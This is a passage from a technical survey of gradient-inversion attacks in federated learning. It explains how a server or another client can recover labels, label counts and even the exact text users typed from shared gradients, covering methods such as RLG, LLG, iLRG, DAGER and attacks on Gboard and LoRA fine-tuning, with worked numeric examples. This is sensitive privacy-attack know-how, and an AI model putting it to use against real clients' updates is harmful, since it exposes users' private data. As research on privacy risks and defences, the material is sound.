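All three rules assume a one-hot label, but people often train classifiers with softer labels. *Label smoothing*, for example, takes a share α of the label away from the true class and spreads it evenly over all C classes, so the true class has the target 1 − α + α/C and every other class has α/C. (Some versions spread the share over the wrong classes only.) The residual is still the prediction minus the label, but the sign of each entry now depends on whether the prediction for that class is above or below its target.

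Early in training, the signs of the residuals usually still reveal the label. With ten classes and α = 0.1, an untrained classifier gives each class a probability of about 0.1. The true class then has a residual of about 0.1 − 0.91 = −0.81, and each of the others has about 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09.

They become misleading once the classifier assigns a wrong class less than its small target. In the worked example the prediction is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and class 2 is true. With α = 0.3 the label is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the residual is

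(0.565, −0.555, −0.010)

Two entries are now negative and only class 1's is positive, so the inner-product rule wrongly returns class 1. Choosing the entry with the largest absolute value gives the same wrong answer.

The true class's residual can turn positive as well. If α is 0.1 and a well-trained classifier predicts (0.02, 0.96, 0.02), it has overshot its target of 0.933, and the residual is (−0.013, 0.027, −0.013). An observer who looks for negative entries would pick both wrong classes. The inner-product rule still finds the true class, because it picks the class whose sign differs from all the rest. Smoothing also prevents the rounding problem because, as *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) explains, it keeps the residual from vanishing when the classifier becomes overconfident. If α is spread over the wrong classes only, a prediction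 of exactly 1 for the true class leaves that class with a residual of α.

*Mixup* blends two training examples into one, for instance 70% of one picture and 30% of another, and blends their labels in the same proportions. If the two pictures belong to classes 2 and 3, the label is (0, 0.7, 0.3), and the prediction from the worked example gives a residual of (0.665, −0.455, −0.210). The negative entries show both classes but not their proportions. The inner-product rule returns class 1, which is the class of neither picture.

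DLG's search doesn't need a one-hot label, so in principle it can handle soft ones, but in practice it is imprecise. When Wang and colleagues tried it on smoothed and mixed labels with LeNet and the ten-class CIFAR-10 images, the error summed over the label's entries averaged between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the setting.

### Recovering a soft label exactly

An observer who has the weights and a bias gradient can recover soft labels too, because dividing by the bias gradient still gives the features, which lead to the label. Without a bias, the observer has to choose between candidate labels that come from different values of λ, the scale that turns a row of the gradient into the features, and Wang and colleagues worked out a way to do this.

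They use the pattern that the label ought to have. In a smoothed label, all the entries except the largest are equal. In a mixed label, all the entries except the two largest are zero. So they compute the variance of the remaining entries and look for the λ that brings it down to zero. The method then goes like this:

1. Take the row of the weight gradient with the largest entries overall.
2. Multiply it by a trial value of λ to get trial features.
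3. Run these through the last layer's weights and a softmax to get a trial prediction.
4. Subtract the residual that this λ implies, which gives a trial label.
5. Compute the variance of the label's smaller entries, and adjust λ to reduce it.

The smoothed example with α = 0.3 shows how the observer can choose λ without knowing α. The row for class 2 is −0.555 times the features (1, 0, 2). At λ = −2.00, the trial label is (0.19, 0.73, 0.08). This is a possible label, with no negative entries, but its two smaller entries differ, so it isn't a smoothed label. At λ = −1.80, the trial label is (0.10, 0.80, 0.10), and the variance of the two smaller entries is zero. This is the true label, and λ times the row gives the true features.

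Searching for λ is difficult. In an untrained network, the first minimum the search reaches is usually the right one, but in a trained ResNet18, Wang and colleagues found a false minimum at about 2.24 when the true λ was 4.27. They therefore begin with a gradient-based search and, if that fails, switch to a particle swarm, which moves 200 trial values at once and steers them towards the best one found so far. Very large values of λ also give a variance near zero, because the huge logits turn the trial label into a one-hot label for whichever class they favour, so the search range has to be limited. Since λ is one divided by the residual, the true λ lies outside this range when the prediction is very close to the label, and the method then fails.

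With ResNet50, the method recovered 99.1% to 100% of smoothed labels across the three image collections, with α drawn at random between 0 and 0.5 for each example. It recovered 97.6% to 100% of mixup labels. Wang and colleagues report accuracy above 95% under various conditions, but with an untrained AlexNet, an older image network, the method recovered 94.6% of smoothed labels and 88.3% of mixup labels on Flowers-17.

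The method requires that the gradient come from one example or one mixed pair, and that the observer have the last layer's exact weights. A server can therefore use this attack, but an eavesdropper who has only the gradient cannot. The observer must also know which kind of label the client used, which a server normally knows if it sets the training recipe. Wang and colleagues say the method would work for other kinds of label if someone designed a suitable criterion for them.

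Smoothing protects the input even less. *MineGrad* (2026) reconstructs texts from the gradients of a text classifier. With smoothing at four levels of α from 0.1 to 0.4, it recovered every token of 16-token texts at all four levels, and 76% to 78% of the tokens in 32-token texts. The attack relies on a residual of about 1, which smoothing lowers only to 1 − α/C.

Researchers who reconstruct inputs now mostly treat label recovery as a solved problem. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), which reconstructs images from partial updates to large vision models, assumes that the server has the labels because earlier work could often read them from the final layer. That assumption is reasonable for a single example with a one-hot label, except when the classifier has two classes and no bias term.

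But a single training text contains many examples in this sense, because a language model learns to predict the next token at every position. A 16-token message has about 16 labels, all in one gradient. Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026), in *FedSpy-LLM*, describe such gradients as entangling several tokens and their positions. The rules in iDLG don't cover this case, and Zhao and colleagues say that their method works only if the observer gets a separate gradient for every example.

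## Finding which labels occur in a batch

A client that trains on N examples at once uploads the average of their N gradients. In the weight gradient, the average mixes residuals with features. The bias gradient is simpler because it contains only the residuals. For class j it is

bias gradient = (average of pⱼ over the batch) − (class j's share of the batch)

The observer sees the difference but neither of the two terms. Even so, its sign is often enough to establish label presence.

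### What a negative entry proves

If no example in the batch belongs to class j, every label has a 0 in position j. Entry j of every residual is then pⱼ, which is positive, so entry j of the bias gradient, the average of the residuals, is positive too. If that entry is negative, the batch must contain class j.

The same argument works for the weight gradient if no feature is negative. Each entry in row j is an average of terms of the form (pⱼ − yⱼ)hₘ. If class j is absent, every term is a probability times a nonnegative feature, so a single negative entry in the row proves that the class is in the batch. Wainakh and colleagues base their attack on this property and a second one about label counts.

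The entries of the bias gradient sum to zero for a batch, just as they do for one example. Unless every entry is zero, at least one is negative, and the observer can be certain that its class occurs in the batch.

The converse fails, because a class can be present and still have a positive entry. Take a batch with one example of class 1 and one of class 2:

| | probability of class 1 | label entry for class 1 | residual for class 1 |
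|---|---|---|---|
| example of class 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| example of class 2 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| average | 0.75 | 0.5 | +0.25 |

The classifier was nearly right about the first example, which left a residual of only −0.1, but badly wrong about the second. The average residual is +0.25, although half the batch belongs to class 1.

A class has a negative entry only if the probabilities the classifier gives it, added up over the whole batch, come to less than its number of examples. This condition is easy to meet when there are many classes. An untrained classifier with 1,000 classes gives each one a probability of about 0.1%, which adds up to about 0.1 over a batch of 100, so a class with one example has a negative entry. With ten classes, each gets about 10%, which adds up to about 10, so any class with fewer than ten examples has a positive entry.

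In a trained classifier, the classes at risk of being missed are the ones it confuses with others. Suppose a batch has one husky and four malamutes, and the classifier gives "husky" a probability of 0.7 for the husky and 0.1 for each malamute. These probabilities add up to 1.1, which is more than the one husky in the batch, so the gradient entry for "husky" is positive.

### The minimum-entry rule

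The weight gradient can reveal some classes whose negative terms are outweighed in the bias gradient. Suppose the two examples in the table have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1). The row for class 1 is then (−0.05, 0.30). Its sum, which here equals the bias gradient for class 1, is positive, but its first entry is negative because only the example of class 1 activates the first feature.

In *See through Gradients*, Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) present GradInversion, a method that reconstructs whole batches of images and needs the labels first. They point out that a gradient row with a negative sum must contain a negative entry, but a row with a negative entry can have a positive sum. They therefore rank the classes by the smallest entry in each class's row and take the K lowest as the batch's labels, where K is the batch size.

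On 10,000 ImageNet training pictures from 1,000 classes, the minimum rule recovered more labels than the older sum rule, which uses the row sums. In batches of 8, the minimum rule recovered 99.6% of the labels and the sum rule 95.9%. In batches of 96, the figures were 97.9% and 80.5%.

Those batches contained no class twice, which the rule requires because it always returns K different classes. If each picture is equally likely to come from any of 1,000 classes, a repeat becomes more likely than not at 38 pictures, and only about one in a hundred batches of 96 has none. Yin and colleagues are therefore too generous in saying that batches much smaller than the number of classes generally have no repeats. A phone's photos probably repeat classes far more often than random draws do. An observer can avoid the problem by returning every class with a negative entry. With non-negative features,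 this version never names an absent class, though it can still miss a present one. This would happen if the features in the example were (1, 0) and (1, 1), because the row would be (0.25, 0.30), with no negative entry.

The rule fails when features can be negative. A wrong class's probability times a negative feature is negative, so the rows of absent classes also contain negative entries. This happens in EfficientNetB0, an image classifier whose swish activation function can return negative values. *Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training* (Dang, Thakkar and colleagues, 2021) tested the rule on this model with batches of 10 pictures. The rule found every label, but its precision was 1%. Only about 10 classes per batch were right, so it must have returned practically all 1,000. The bias gradient doesn't have this weakness, but Dang and colleagues assume an observer who has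 only the weight gradient.

### Taking the batch apart: RLG

Revealing Labels from Gradients (RLG) works whether the features are positive or negative. The observer needs the last layer's weight gradient and a list that matches the gradient's rows to classes, but not the model's weights.

Put the residuals of the batch in a table R, with one row per example, and the features in a table H, also with one row per example. The gradient is then RᵀH/N. The observer sees only this product, but knows that each row of R has exactly one negative entry, at the true class. RLG uses this as follows:

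1. Compute the rank of the gradient, which is the number of independent rows from which all its other rows can be built. One example gives a gradient of rank one, and S examples normally give rank S, so the rank is the number of examples.
2. Factor the gradient with a singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a product of simpler ones. One of the factors has S numbers for each class. Treat them as the coordinates of a point.
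3. For each class, ask whether a hyperplane (a flat surface) through the origin can separate its point from the points of all other classes. Linear programming, a standard technique for problems with linear inequalities, answers this.
4. Return the classes that can be separated.

The test works because the factoring preserves the residuals. For each example, there is a direction in the S-dimensional space whose dot product with each class's point equals the example's residual for that class. The residual is negative for the true class and positive for all others, so the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to that direction has the true class alone on one side. Every class that occurs in the batch therefore passes the test.

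An absent class can also pass, because the test accepts any direction, including those that don't correspond to a real example. Suppose there are three classes, and the batch has one example of class 1 with the residual (−0.6, 0.3, 0.3) and one of class 2 with (0.3, −0.6, 0.3). Adding the two and flipping the signs gives (0.3, 0.3, −0.6). Only the entry for class 3 is negative, so class 3 passes, although the batch contains no example of it.

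Dang and colleagues require S to be smaller than both the number of classes and the number of features. If there are more examples than features, the gradient has too few independent directions to hold every residual, and even a present class can fail. In practice, the batch normally needs at least two fewer examples than there are classes. With only one fewer, combinations of the residuals can normally produce any list of numbers that sums to zero, so every class passes. Nine pictures are therefore enough to make the test useless with ten classes, but the class limit allows much larger batches when there are 1,000.

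Dang and colleagues tested RLG on 100 random batches of each size from ImageNet, using pretrained networks. They compared it with the minimum-entry rule in the version that returns every class with a negative entry. The table gives the share of batches in which each method found exactly the right set:

| Network | Pictures per batch | Minimum-entry rule | RLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 10 | 96% | 97% |
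| ResNet50 | 50 | 27% | 27% |
| ResNet50 | 100 | 4% | 2% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 50 | 0% | 95% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 100 | 0% | 78% |

The low figures for ResNet50 understate how well both methods work, because a single missing class makes the whole set count as wrong. In batches of 100, RLG still found 96.6% of the labels, and 97.8% of the classes it returned were correct. The labels it missed may belong to images that ResNet50 classified correctly with high confidence, which contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Dang and colleagues warn of precision problems when the gradient is close to zero.

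### Speech, and updates after several steps

A speech recogniser makes one classification for each word piece it writes out, so a single recording has many labels. Dang and colleagues applied RLG to a recogniser with 16,000 word pieces. The recogniser uses tanh before its last layer, which rules out the minimum-entry rule. They computed one gradient from each of 402 short recordings, whose transcripts had up to 50 characters.

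RLG found exactly the right set of word pieces for 98.8% of the recordings with an untrained model, 95.5% after 4,000 training steps and 93.3% after 10,000. Its only errors were extra word pieces, and it never missed one that occurred. With the untrained model, a search in the style of Deep Leakage from Gradients, which looks for the labels and the recogniser's internal inputs together, found the right set for only 1.8% of the recordings. Solving 16,000 linear programs is slow, so Dang and colleagues first used a faster method to discard classes that could not be separated from the 500 points farthest from the origin. Each recording then took less than five minutes on an ordinary processor. They went on to rebuild whole transcripts from these sets.

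When they averaged the gradient over four or eight recordings, RLG made no errors. Federated clients often take several steps before they upload anything, though, and here the results were weaker:

- After four steps with one recording each, the set was exactly right in 53.5% of cases.
- After eight steps, it was right in 16.0%, although RLG still found 86.2% of the word pieces.
- After two steps with two recordings each, it was right in 33.0%.

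In theory, taking several steps should make no difference, because with plain gradient descent the total update is still a sum of residuals times features, and every residual still has one negative entry. Dang and colleagues report the drop but don't explain it. The rank also gave a poor estimate of the number of labels, with an average error of about 8 after eight steps, which they attribute to numerical precision. They therefore gave RLG the true number. A server would usually know how many recordings a client used but not how many word pieces they contained, so the multi-step results are somewhat optimistic. Eight steps is also few compared with the 240 in the FedAvg example from McMahan and colleagues.

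### Language models: the labels are the text

When a language model trains on the sentence "learning online is not so private", the label after "learning" is "online", the label after "online" is "is", and so on. A gradient that reveals which labels occur thus reveals which words the user wrote.

Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, tested this on the next-word model in Gboard, Google's keyboard app for Android. The model, which they extracted from the app, has a dictionary of 9,502 words and a last layer with only 96 features. They trained it for one step on the sentence above, adding a marker for the start of the sentence so that "learning" was a label too. The bias gradient was negative only for the sentence's six words. Each of these entries was between −1 and −0.99, because the model had given each of these words a very low probability.

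(Their paper describes the quantity as the new weights minus the old, but the values it prints are the learning rate times the gradient. Gradient descent raises the biases of the typed words, so an observer who subtracts the old weights from the new ones should look for positive entries.)

The next experiment used between 16 and 256 text messages of four words each. Word recovery stayed accurate whether the client took one step or trained for up to 1,000 passes. A client with 256 messages has about 1,000 labels, far more than the 96 features, so RLG could not have worked, but reading labels from the sign of the bias gradient has no such limit. This method should work best for uncommon words, since a word typed once is missed only if its probabilities over all positions add up to more than 1. A word that isn't in the dictionary, such as an unusual name, is safe because the model replaces it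 with a marker for unknown words, and the observer recovers only the marker.

Suliman and Leith wrote that Gboard did not yet use secure aggregation. A year later, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) described how Google had added secure aggregation and differential privacy to the app.

*Decepticons* (2022), an attack in which the server tampers with the model, also starts its list of tokens with every token whose bias gradient entry is negative. Many newer language models have no bias in the output layer, and their features can be negative, so neither sign rule applies to them. For a model that has no such bias and uses the same weight table to read and predict tokens, *Decepticons* keeps the tokens whose rows in the table's gradient have a size above a cutoff.

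### Fine-tuning a whole language model

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, get more out of the output layer than a list of words. They write out the row for one token, with its sign reversed, as a difference:

−row = (sum of the features at every position that the token followed) − (sum of the features at all positions, each times the probability that the model gave the token there)

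This is again the residual times the features, summed over all positions and weighted by each client's share. The row for "private" therefore contains the features the model produced after reading "learning online is not so". An observer with the weights can run any guessed beginning of a sentence through the model and check whether the resulting features point in the same direction as the row of a candidate next word. The attack builds sentences word by word in this way, giving priority to fluent ones, and checks each finished sentence against other parts of the gradient. It then subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences and repeats the process on what remains.

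The observer here is another client. It receives the global model before and after a round, so it can calculate the average gradient and subtract its own part. In one test, four clients each trained a small model, Pythia-160M, on 32 movie-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word and produced no false ones. Without the comparison to the output rows, it recovered none.

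Recovery falls towards zero as the number of tokens grows, and with longer texts of up to 96 tokens, a third of the sentences the attack accepted were wrong. The attack works best on one family of architectures. On GPT-2, which is outside that family, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences across all the tests, and 38 of them were right.

The gradient of a language model's input embeddings can make it even easier to find which words occur. The model looks up each input token's row in an embedding table, and if the output layer has a separate table, as in Pythia, only the rows it looked up get a gradient. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 866 of the 921 tokens from the non-zero rows in Pythia, with no wrong ones. The missing tokens presumably occurred only at the end of a sentence, where a token is a label but never an input. GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, so the output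 layer adds a gradient to practically every row, and zeros no longer show which tokens are absent. The researchers still found 875 of 906 tokens in GPT-2 by keeping the rows with the largest gradients, but only 21% of the tokens they kept were right.

### A frozen output layer

Clients can also keep the output layer fixed and train only other parts of the model. The observer then has no last-layer gradient, so the rules and tests above do not apply. In language modelling, this protects very little, because the labels are the input text shifted by one position, and the gradients of other layers reveal the input.

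*DAGER* (2024) recovers text from the gradients of the first two attention layers alone. As in the last layer, the gradient of an attention layer's weights is a product in which one factor is the layer's input. If there are fewer tokens than the model's hidden dimension (the length of the vector that represents each token), the vector for every token that occurred is a combination of the gradient's columns, which is almost never true of a token that didn't occur. The attack therefore tests every token in the vocabulary at every position against the first layer's gradient, then uses the second layer's gradient to join the tokens it finds into sentences.

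When GPT-2 was trained to predict the next token, *DAGER* recovered over 99% of the words and word pairs in batches of up to 32 reviews. The attack misses the last token of each text because that token is never an input, so freezing the output layer would hide about one label per text. At 64 reviews per batch, the attack recovered almost nothing because the number of tokens was too close to GPT-2's hidden dimension of 768 or exceeded it. On LLaMA-2 7B, which has a hidden dimension of 4,096, the attack still worked almost perfectly with 128 reviews per batch.

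In text classification, unlike next-word prediction, an observer who has the text may still lack the label, since the sentiment of a review isn't one of its words. But a pretrained model usually has no output layer for the new task, so the clients have to train one. In *MineGrad*, for example, the clients freeze the pretrained model and train the classification layer together with a few small matrices. The server still gets the last layer's gradient, so everything said about ordinary classifiers applies. Meerza and colleagues also recover the labels separately when the task is classification, while for next-word prediction they reconstruct only the text.

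### Training only small added parts

The small matrices in *MineGrad* come from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is popular because it keeps uploads small. LoRA freezes a weight matrix, trains two thin matrices A and B, and adds their product to the frozen weights. The width r of these thin matrices is the rank. *DAGER* also works on LoRA gradients, but only if the number of tokens is below both r and the hidden dimension. With r = 256 it recovered about 94% to 95% of the words and word pairs. *MineGrad* gives 1 to 64 as the typical range for r, and with r = 16 a message of 17 tokens would be too long. Meerza and colleagues explain the difficulty by noting that the small gradient does not constrain some directions, so many different texts fit it about equally well.

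So LoRA makes it harder for an honest-but-curious server to find the words. A malicious server can get around this by sending the clients a manipulated pretrained model, as the attack in *MineGrad* does.

Where clients put the trainable parts also matters. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, studied adapters, small trainable modules that sit between frozen layers. When an adapter comes directly after the embedding table, its input is a fixed function of the token, so the observer can check each word in the vocabulary against the adapter's gradient and list the words that occurred. With this list and the gradients of the other adapters, Chen and colleagues recovered over 99% of the words and word pairs in batches of up to 128 texts. The attack needs the adapter after the embedding table, and they say it would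 not carry over directly to other methods such as LoRA.

If clients put LoRA matrices on the output layer itself, the residual reappears. The logits are then Wh + BAh, and the gradient with respect to B is

(p − y)(Ah)ᵀ

This gradient has one row per token, like the ordinary last-layer gradient, with the r numbers in Ah in place of the features. An observer could apply RLG to it directly, as long as the batch has fewer than r labels.

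## Counting how often each label occurs

A large batch may contain nearly every class, so a list of its classes may reveal little about the client. The number of examples in each class still shows what kind of data the client mostly has. The bias gradient also depends on these counts, but the observer has to estimate one other quantity to recover them.

### The counting identity

A class's share of the batch is its count divided by the batch size B. Since the bias gradient is the average prediction minus this share, rearranging gives

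count of class i = B × (average prediction for i − bias gradient for i)

This holds exactly, at any stage of training, for softmax with cross-entropy and one-hot labels. The observer sees the bias gradient, and a server knows B. Only the client knows the average prediction, because it depends on the client's examples.

An untrained classifier with four classes gives each class a probability of about 0.25. If a batch of eight examples produces the bias gradient (−0.25, 0.125, 0, 0.125), class 1 occurs 8 × (0.25 − (−0.25)) = 4 times in the batch, and the other classes occur 1, 2 and 1 times.

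Now suppose the classifier has had some training, and its average prediction for the same batch is (0.45, 0.125, 0.25, 0.175). The bias gradient is then (−0.05, 0, 0, 0.05). An observer who still assumes 0.25 for every class gets counts of (2.4, 2, 2, 1.6), which look almost balanced, although half of the batch belongs to class 1. Each count is off by B times the error in the assumed average prediction for that class. For class 1, the count is off by 8 × 0.20 = 1.6.

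The bias gradient alone isn't enough to correct this mistake, because quite different batches can produce the same gradient. A batch with two examples of each class and an average prediction of (0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.30) also gives (−0.05, 0, 0, 0.05).

The observer can still get a guaranteed minimum count without estimating anything. Predictions are always positive, so the count must be greater than −B times the bias gradient. For class 1, that means more than 2, so at least 3, in the untrained case, but the minimum is only 1 in the trained case. With many classes, this minimum is often the exact count, because an untrained classifier's predictions for any one class add up to much less than 1 over the batch.

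As the batch size B grows, the observer can estimate each label's proportion more accurately but has more difficulty recovering its exact count. Rounding to the correct count requires knowing the average prediction to within 1/(2B), which is about 0.06 for a batch of eight and 0.0001 for a batch of 4,096. The average strays less from its typical value in larger batches, but this error shrinks only as 1/√B.

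If the client uses label smoothing with parameter α, the identity gives the sum of the smoothed label entries for each class, which is (1 − α) × count + αB/C for C classes. With α = 0.1, the four examples of class 1 appear as 3.8. An observer who knows α can recover the original count.

### Impact and offset

Label Leakage from Gradients (LLG), the attack by Wainakh and colleagues, applies the identity to the weight gradient. It adds up each class's row and writes the sum as

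row sum for i ≈ count of i × m + sᵢ

The *impact* m is how much the row sum changes when the batch has one more example of the class. It equals −(sum of the features)/B and is the same for every class. The *offset* sᵢ is the average prediction for class i times the sum of the features, so it differs between classes. Dividing the equation by the sum of the features gives the counting identity again.

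The derivation takes the features out of the batch average by treating them as the same for every example. The client actually multiplies each example's residual by that example's features before averaging, so an example with large features contributes more to the gradient. Suppose the untrained classifier's batch has counts (4, 1, 2, 1), but the features of each class 1 example add up to 5 and those of every other example add up to 10. The average feature sum is 7.5, and an observer who uses it estimates the counts as (2.67, 1.33, 2.67, 1.33). Each estimate is the true count multiplied by the ratio of that class's feature sum to the average.

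The simplification is harmless if all examples have about the same feature sum. This is plausible for an untrained network with sigmoid activations, which Wainakh and colleagues used in most of their tests. It is also harmless if the feature sums vary but are unrelated to the residuals, because the errors then tend to cancel in a large batch. Training makes the simplification riskier, since a network can learn to respond more strongly to some classes than to others. An observer who has the bias gradient doesn't need the simplification.

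How well an observer can estimate m and sᵢ depends on what else they know:

- With the gradient alone, they add up the negative row sums, divide by B and multiply by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of classes. This gives the impact. They set the offsets to zero.
- With the model as well, they run dummy images through it (all black, all white or random pixels), in batches that carry a single label. The row for that label gives the impact, and the rows for the other labels give the offsets.
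- With auxiliary data, they do the same with real images of the client's classes.

The attack first adds every class with a negative row sum to its list, because those classes must be present, and subtracts the impact from their row sums. It then subtracts the offsets. Finally, it repeatedly adds the class with the lowest remaining value to the list and subtracts the impact from that value, until the list has B labels.

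In the untrained example, with features that add up to 1, the correct impact is −0.125 and every offset is 0.25. With these values, the attack returns (4, 1, 2, 1). Using only the gradient, it estimates the impact as (−0.25/8) × 1.25 = −0.039. It then picks class 1 too many times before that class's value stops being the lowest, and returns (7, 0, 1, 0). The estimate is poor because classes 2, 3 and 4 are present without a negative row sum, which happens mostly when there are few classes.

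Wainakh and colleagues tested this on untrained networks with four image datasets and batches of up to 128. To imitate real users, they gave half of each batch one label and a quarter another. When the client took one step, the attack with auxiliary data identified over 98% of the labels, and the other two versions identified between 77% and 100%. The version that uses only the gradient did best on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, identifying more than 96% of the labels. It identified around 75% on CelebA, where the task was to sort faces into five hair colours. The dummy images worked less well on CIFAR-100, probably because plain white images are a poor substitute for varied photographs.

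LLG is also fast. The version that uses only the gradient finished one series of tests in 54 seconds, while the search method of Zhu and colleagues took 17.4 hours. On a deeper network, ResNet20, even the version with auxiliary data became less accurate for batches of more than two. Wainakh and colleagues attribute this to the network's shortcut connections, which keep gradients in a certain range. Unequal feature sums may also contribute.

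Geng and colleagues use practically the same formula. They feed dummy data into the network to estimate both the predictions and the average feature sum, and then solve directly for each count:

count of i ≈ (sum of the predictions for i) − B × (row sum for i) / (average feature sum)

They compared this with the minimum-entry rule of Yin and colleagues, which returns each class only once. In batches of 16 ImageNet pictures in which one label occurred seven times, the rule found 62.3% of the labels and the formula found 99.2%. When each label occurred twice, the formula found between 94.2% and 100% of the labels in batches of 4 to 256 pictures. They report similar figures for CIFAR-10, but some of those can't be right as described, because a batch of 256 with each label twice would need 128 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten.

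### A separate prediction for each class

These estimates of the average prediction come from data that isn't the client's. They go wrong if the client's mix of classes differs from that of the stand-in data, because a classifier with some training gives different predictions for different classes. It's better to estimate the typical prediction for each class separately and let the counts determine the average. In the example with some training, the typical predictions might be:

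| True class | Probability of class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| class 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| class 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| class 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| class 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

With four, one, two and one examples, these rows average to (0.45, 0.125, 0.25, 0.175), as before. The observer doesn't know the counts N₁ to N₄, but the identity for class 1 now reads

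N₁ = 0.70N₁ + 0.20N₂ + 0.20N₃ + 0.20N₄ + 0.4

The last term is −8 times the bias gradient of −0.05. The other classes give three more equations like this. One of the four is redundant because the entries of the bias gradient sum to zero, but the observer also knows that the counts add up to 8. So N₂ + N₃ + N₄ = 8 − N₁, and the equation becomes 0.30N₁ = 0.20(8 − N₁) + 0.4, which gives N₁ = 4. The remaining equations give N₂ = 1, N₃ = 2 and N₄ = 1. These counts are correct, although the same gradient looked almost balanced to an observer with a uniform guess.

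*Instance-wise Batch Label Restoration via Gradients in Federated Learning* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2023) builds such a system of equations from the last layer's gradient, without auxiliary data. Its method, iLRG, first recovers approximate features for each class. Dividing a class's weight-gradient row by its bias gradient gives this kind of approximation, because the class's own examples dominate the row as long as the classifier gives the class little probability on other examples. Running these features through the last layer and a softmax gives the class's row of predictions. Solving the system with a pseudoinverse, which finds the best fit even when the equations don't quite agree, then gives the counts.

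Across three image datasets and four network architectures, iLRG identified which classes occurred with over 99% accuracy and, in most cases, how many examples each class had with over 96% accuracy. It worked with batches of up to 4,096 examples and with activation functions that can output negative values, such as Swish. LLG needs non-negative features. With Swish, the sum of an example's features can come close to zero, so the observer can't safely divide by it.

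Chen and Vikalo (2024) later tested iLRG in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*. It recovered between 93.6% and 100% of the labels on untrained networks and after a single step. In their tests, its accuracy dropped sharply as the classifier improved.

### What training does to the counts

A well-trained classifier assigns nearly all its probability to the correct class, so its average prediction for each class is close to that class's share of the batch. The bias gradient is therefore close to zero whatever the counts are. Both sides of every equation in the linear system shrink towards zero, so a small error in either side becomes a large error in the estimated counts.

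Suppose training has moved the predictions so far that examples of class 1 get a probability of 0.97 for class 1 and all other examples get 0.02. The equation for class 1 is now

0.05 × N₁ = 0.16 − 8 × (bias gradient for class 1)

If all eight examples behave as expected, the bias gradient is −0.005 and N₁ comes out as 4. But if the classifier is unsure about just one example of another class and gives class 1 a probability of 0.50, the bias gradient rises to 0.055 and N₁ comes out as −5.6. Methods that force counts to stay between 0 and B return 0 instead, which is still wrong.

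LLG keeps some accuracy on a trained model. Wainakh and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits across 750 simulated users, with batches of eight, until its accuracy was about 93%. LLG then identified over 60% of the labels from one gradient (roughly five of eight), with or without auxiliary data. Guessing an even spread of labels identified about 32% (two or three of eight).

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) tested a stronger classifier, which recognised ten kinds of sketch with 97.5% accuracy. Clients fine-tuned only its last layer. The test client had eight sketches, each of a different kind and each the hardest for the model to classify out of 128 of that kind. The observer averaged the gradients of 96 public sketches of each kind, then looked for the combination of these averages that best matched the client's gradient after a single step.

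The attack got seven of the eight labels right (87.5%), while spreading the eight labels evenly over the ten classes would have scored 80%. The fit was also very poor, with a mismatch of 10.84, compared with 11 if all counts were set to zero. When the gradient covered several clients' sketches, the attack's accuracy fell to 75%, worse than the even guess.

Perifanis and Pavlidis blame the hard sketches. The model classified most public sketches correctly, so their average gradients were small, but a few confident mistakes dominated the client's gradient. In a related test with five sketches, the model confidently mistook a circle for a donut. The rows for "circle" and "donut" then had almost the same size, 12.89 and 12.90, although the client had no donut. The signs were more reliable than the sizes. The five most negative entries of the bias gradient included four of the five classes, and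 missed "line" only because the model mistook a triangle for a line.

The examples were deliberately hard, so the results may understate how well an observer can count labels. But easy examples would produce almost no gradient, so the labels in a more typical batch wouldn't necessarily be easier to count.

### Several steps before an upload

If a FedAvg client uses plain gradient descent, the change in the last layer's bias is −η times the sum of its bias gradients, so the counting identity still holds for the whole round:

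total count of i = B × (sum of the average predictions for i over all steps + change in bias for i / η)

The total counts an example each time the client trains on it. The main difficulty is that each step has its own average prediction, and the server never receives the intermediate models.

Geng and colleagues divide the weight change by −η and the number of steps, and treat the result as a gradient of the initial model. This makes a client's labels look more balanced than they are. For example, a client might take two steps on a batch with counts (4, 1, 2, 1). If the bias gradient is (−0.25, 0.125, 0, 0.125) in the first step, it might be (−0.05, 0, 0, 0.05) in the second, because the first step moved the model's predictions toward the label frequencies. The average is (−0.15, 0.0625, 0, 0.0875), and an observer who assumes uniform predictions at both steps estimates the counts as (3.2,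 1.5, 2, 1.3). With more or larger steps, the model drifts further and the estimate gets worse.

In the tests by Wainakh and colleagues, the LLG attacks recovered 55% to 90% of the labels after ten steps on untrained models. The search method of Zhu and colleagues, which doesn't depend on the impact or the offsets, stayed at around 80% for batches of eight as training went on and was more accurate than LLG for most of the run.

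### Simulating the missing models

Chen and Vikalo designed their method, Recovering Labels from Local Updates (RLU), for this situation. It uses the same linear system as the worked example, but builds the table of predictions from a small auxiliary dataset. They call the off-diagonal entries *erroneous confidence*. Each is the average probability that the classifier gives to a wrong class j for examples of class n. These entries are all about 1/C in an untrained classifier and fall towards zero as the classifier improves.

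RLU estimates these probabilities by assuming that the logits for each class are normally distributed. The server runs the auxiliary data through the model. For each class, it computes the mean and covariance of the logits, draws random logits from that distribution and averages their softmax probabilities. For a single step, it then finds the class shares that best fit the bias change by least squares, with each share between 0 and 1 and all shares adding up to 1.

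The normal distribution is useful when there are several steps, because the server can shift its mean to imitate training. The full method goes like this:

1. Estimate the wrong-class probabilities for the model that the server sent out, and again for the model that the client returned.
2. Average the two sets and solve the linear system for a first guess at the counts.
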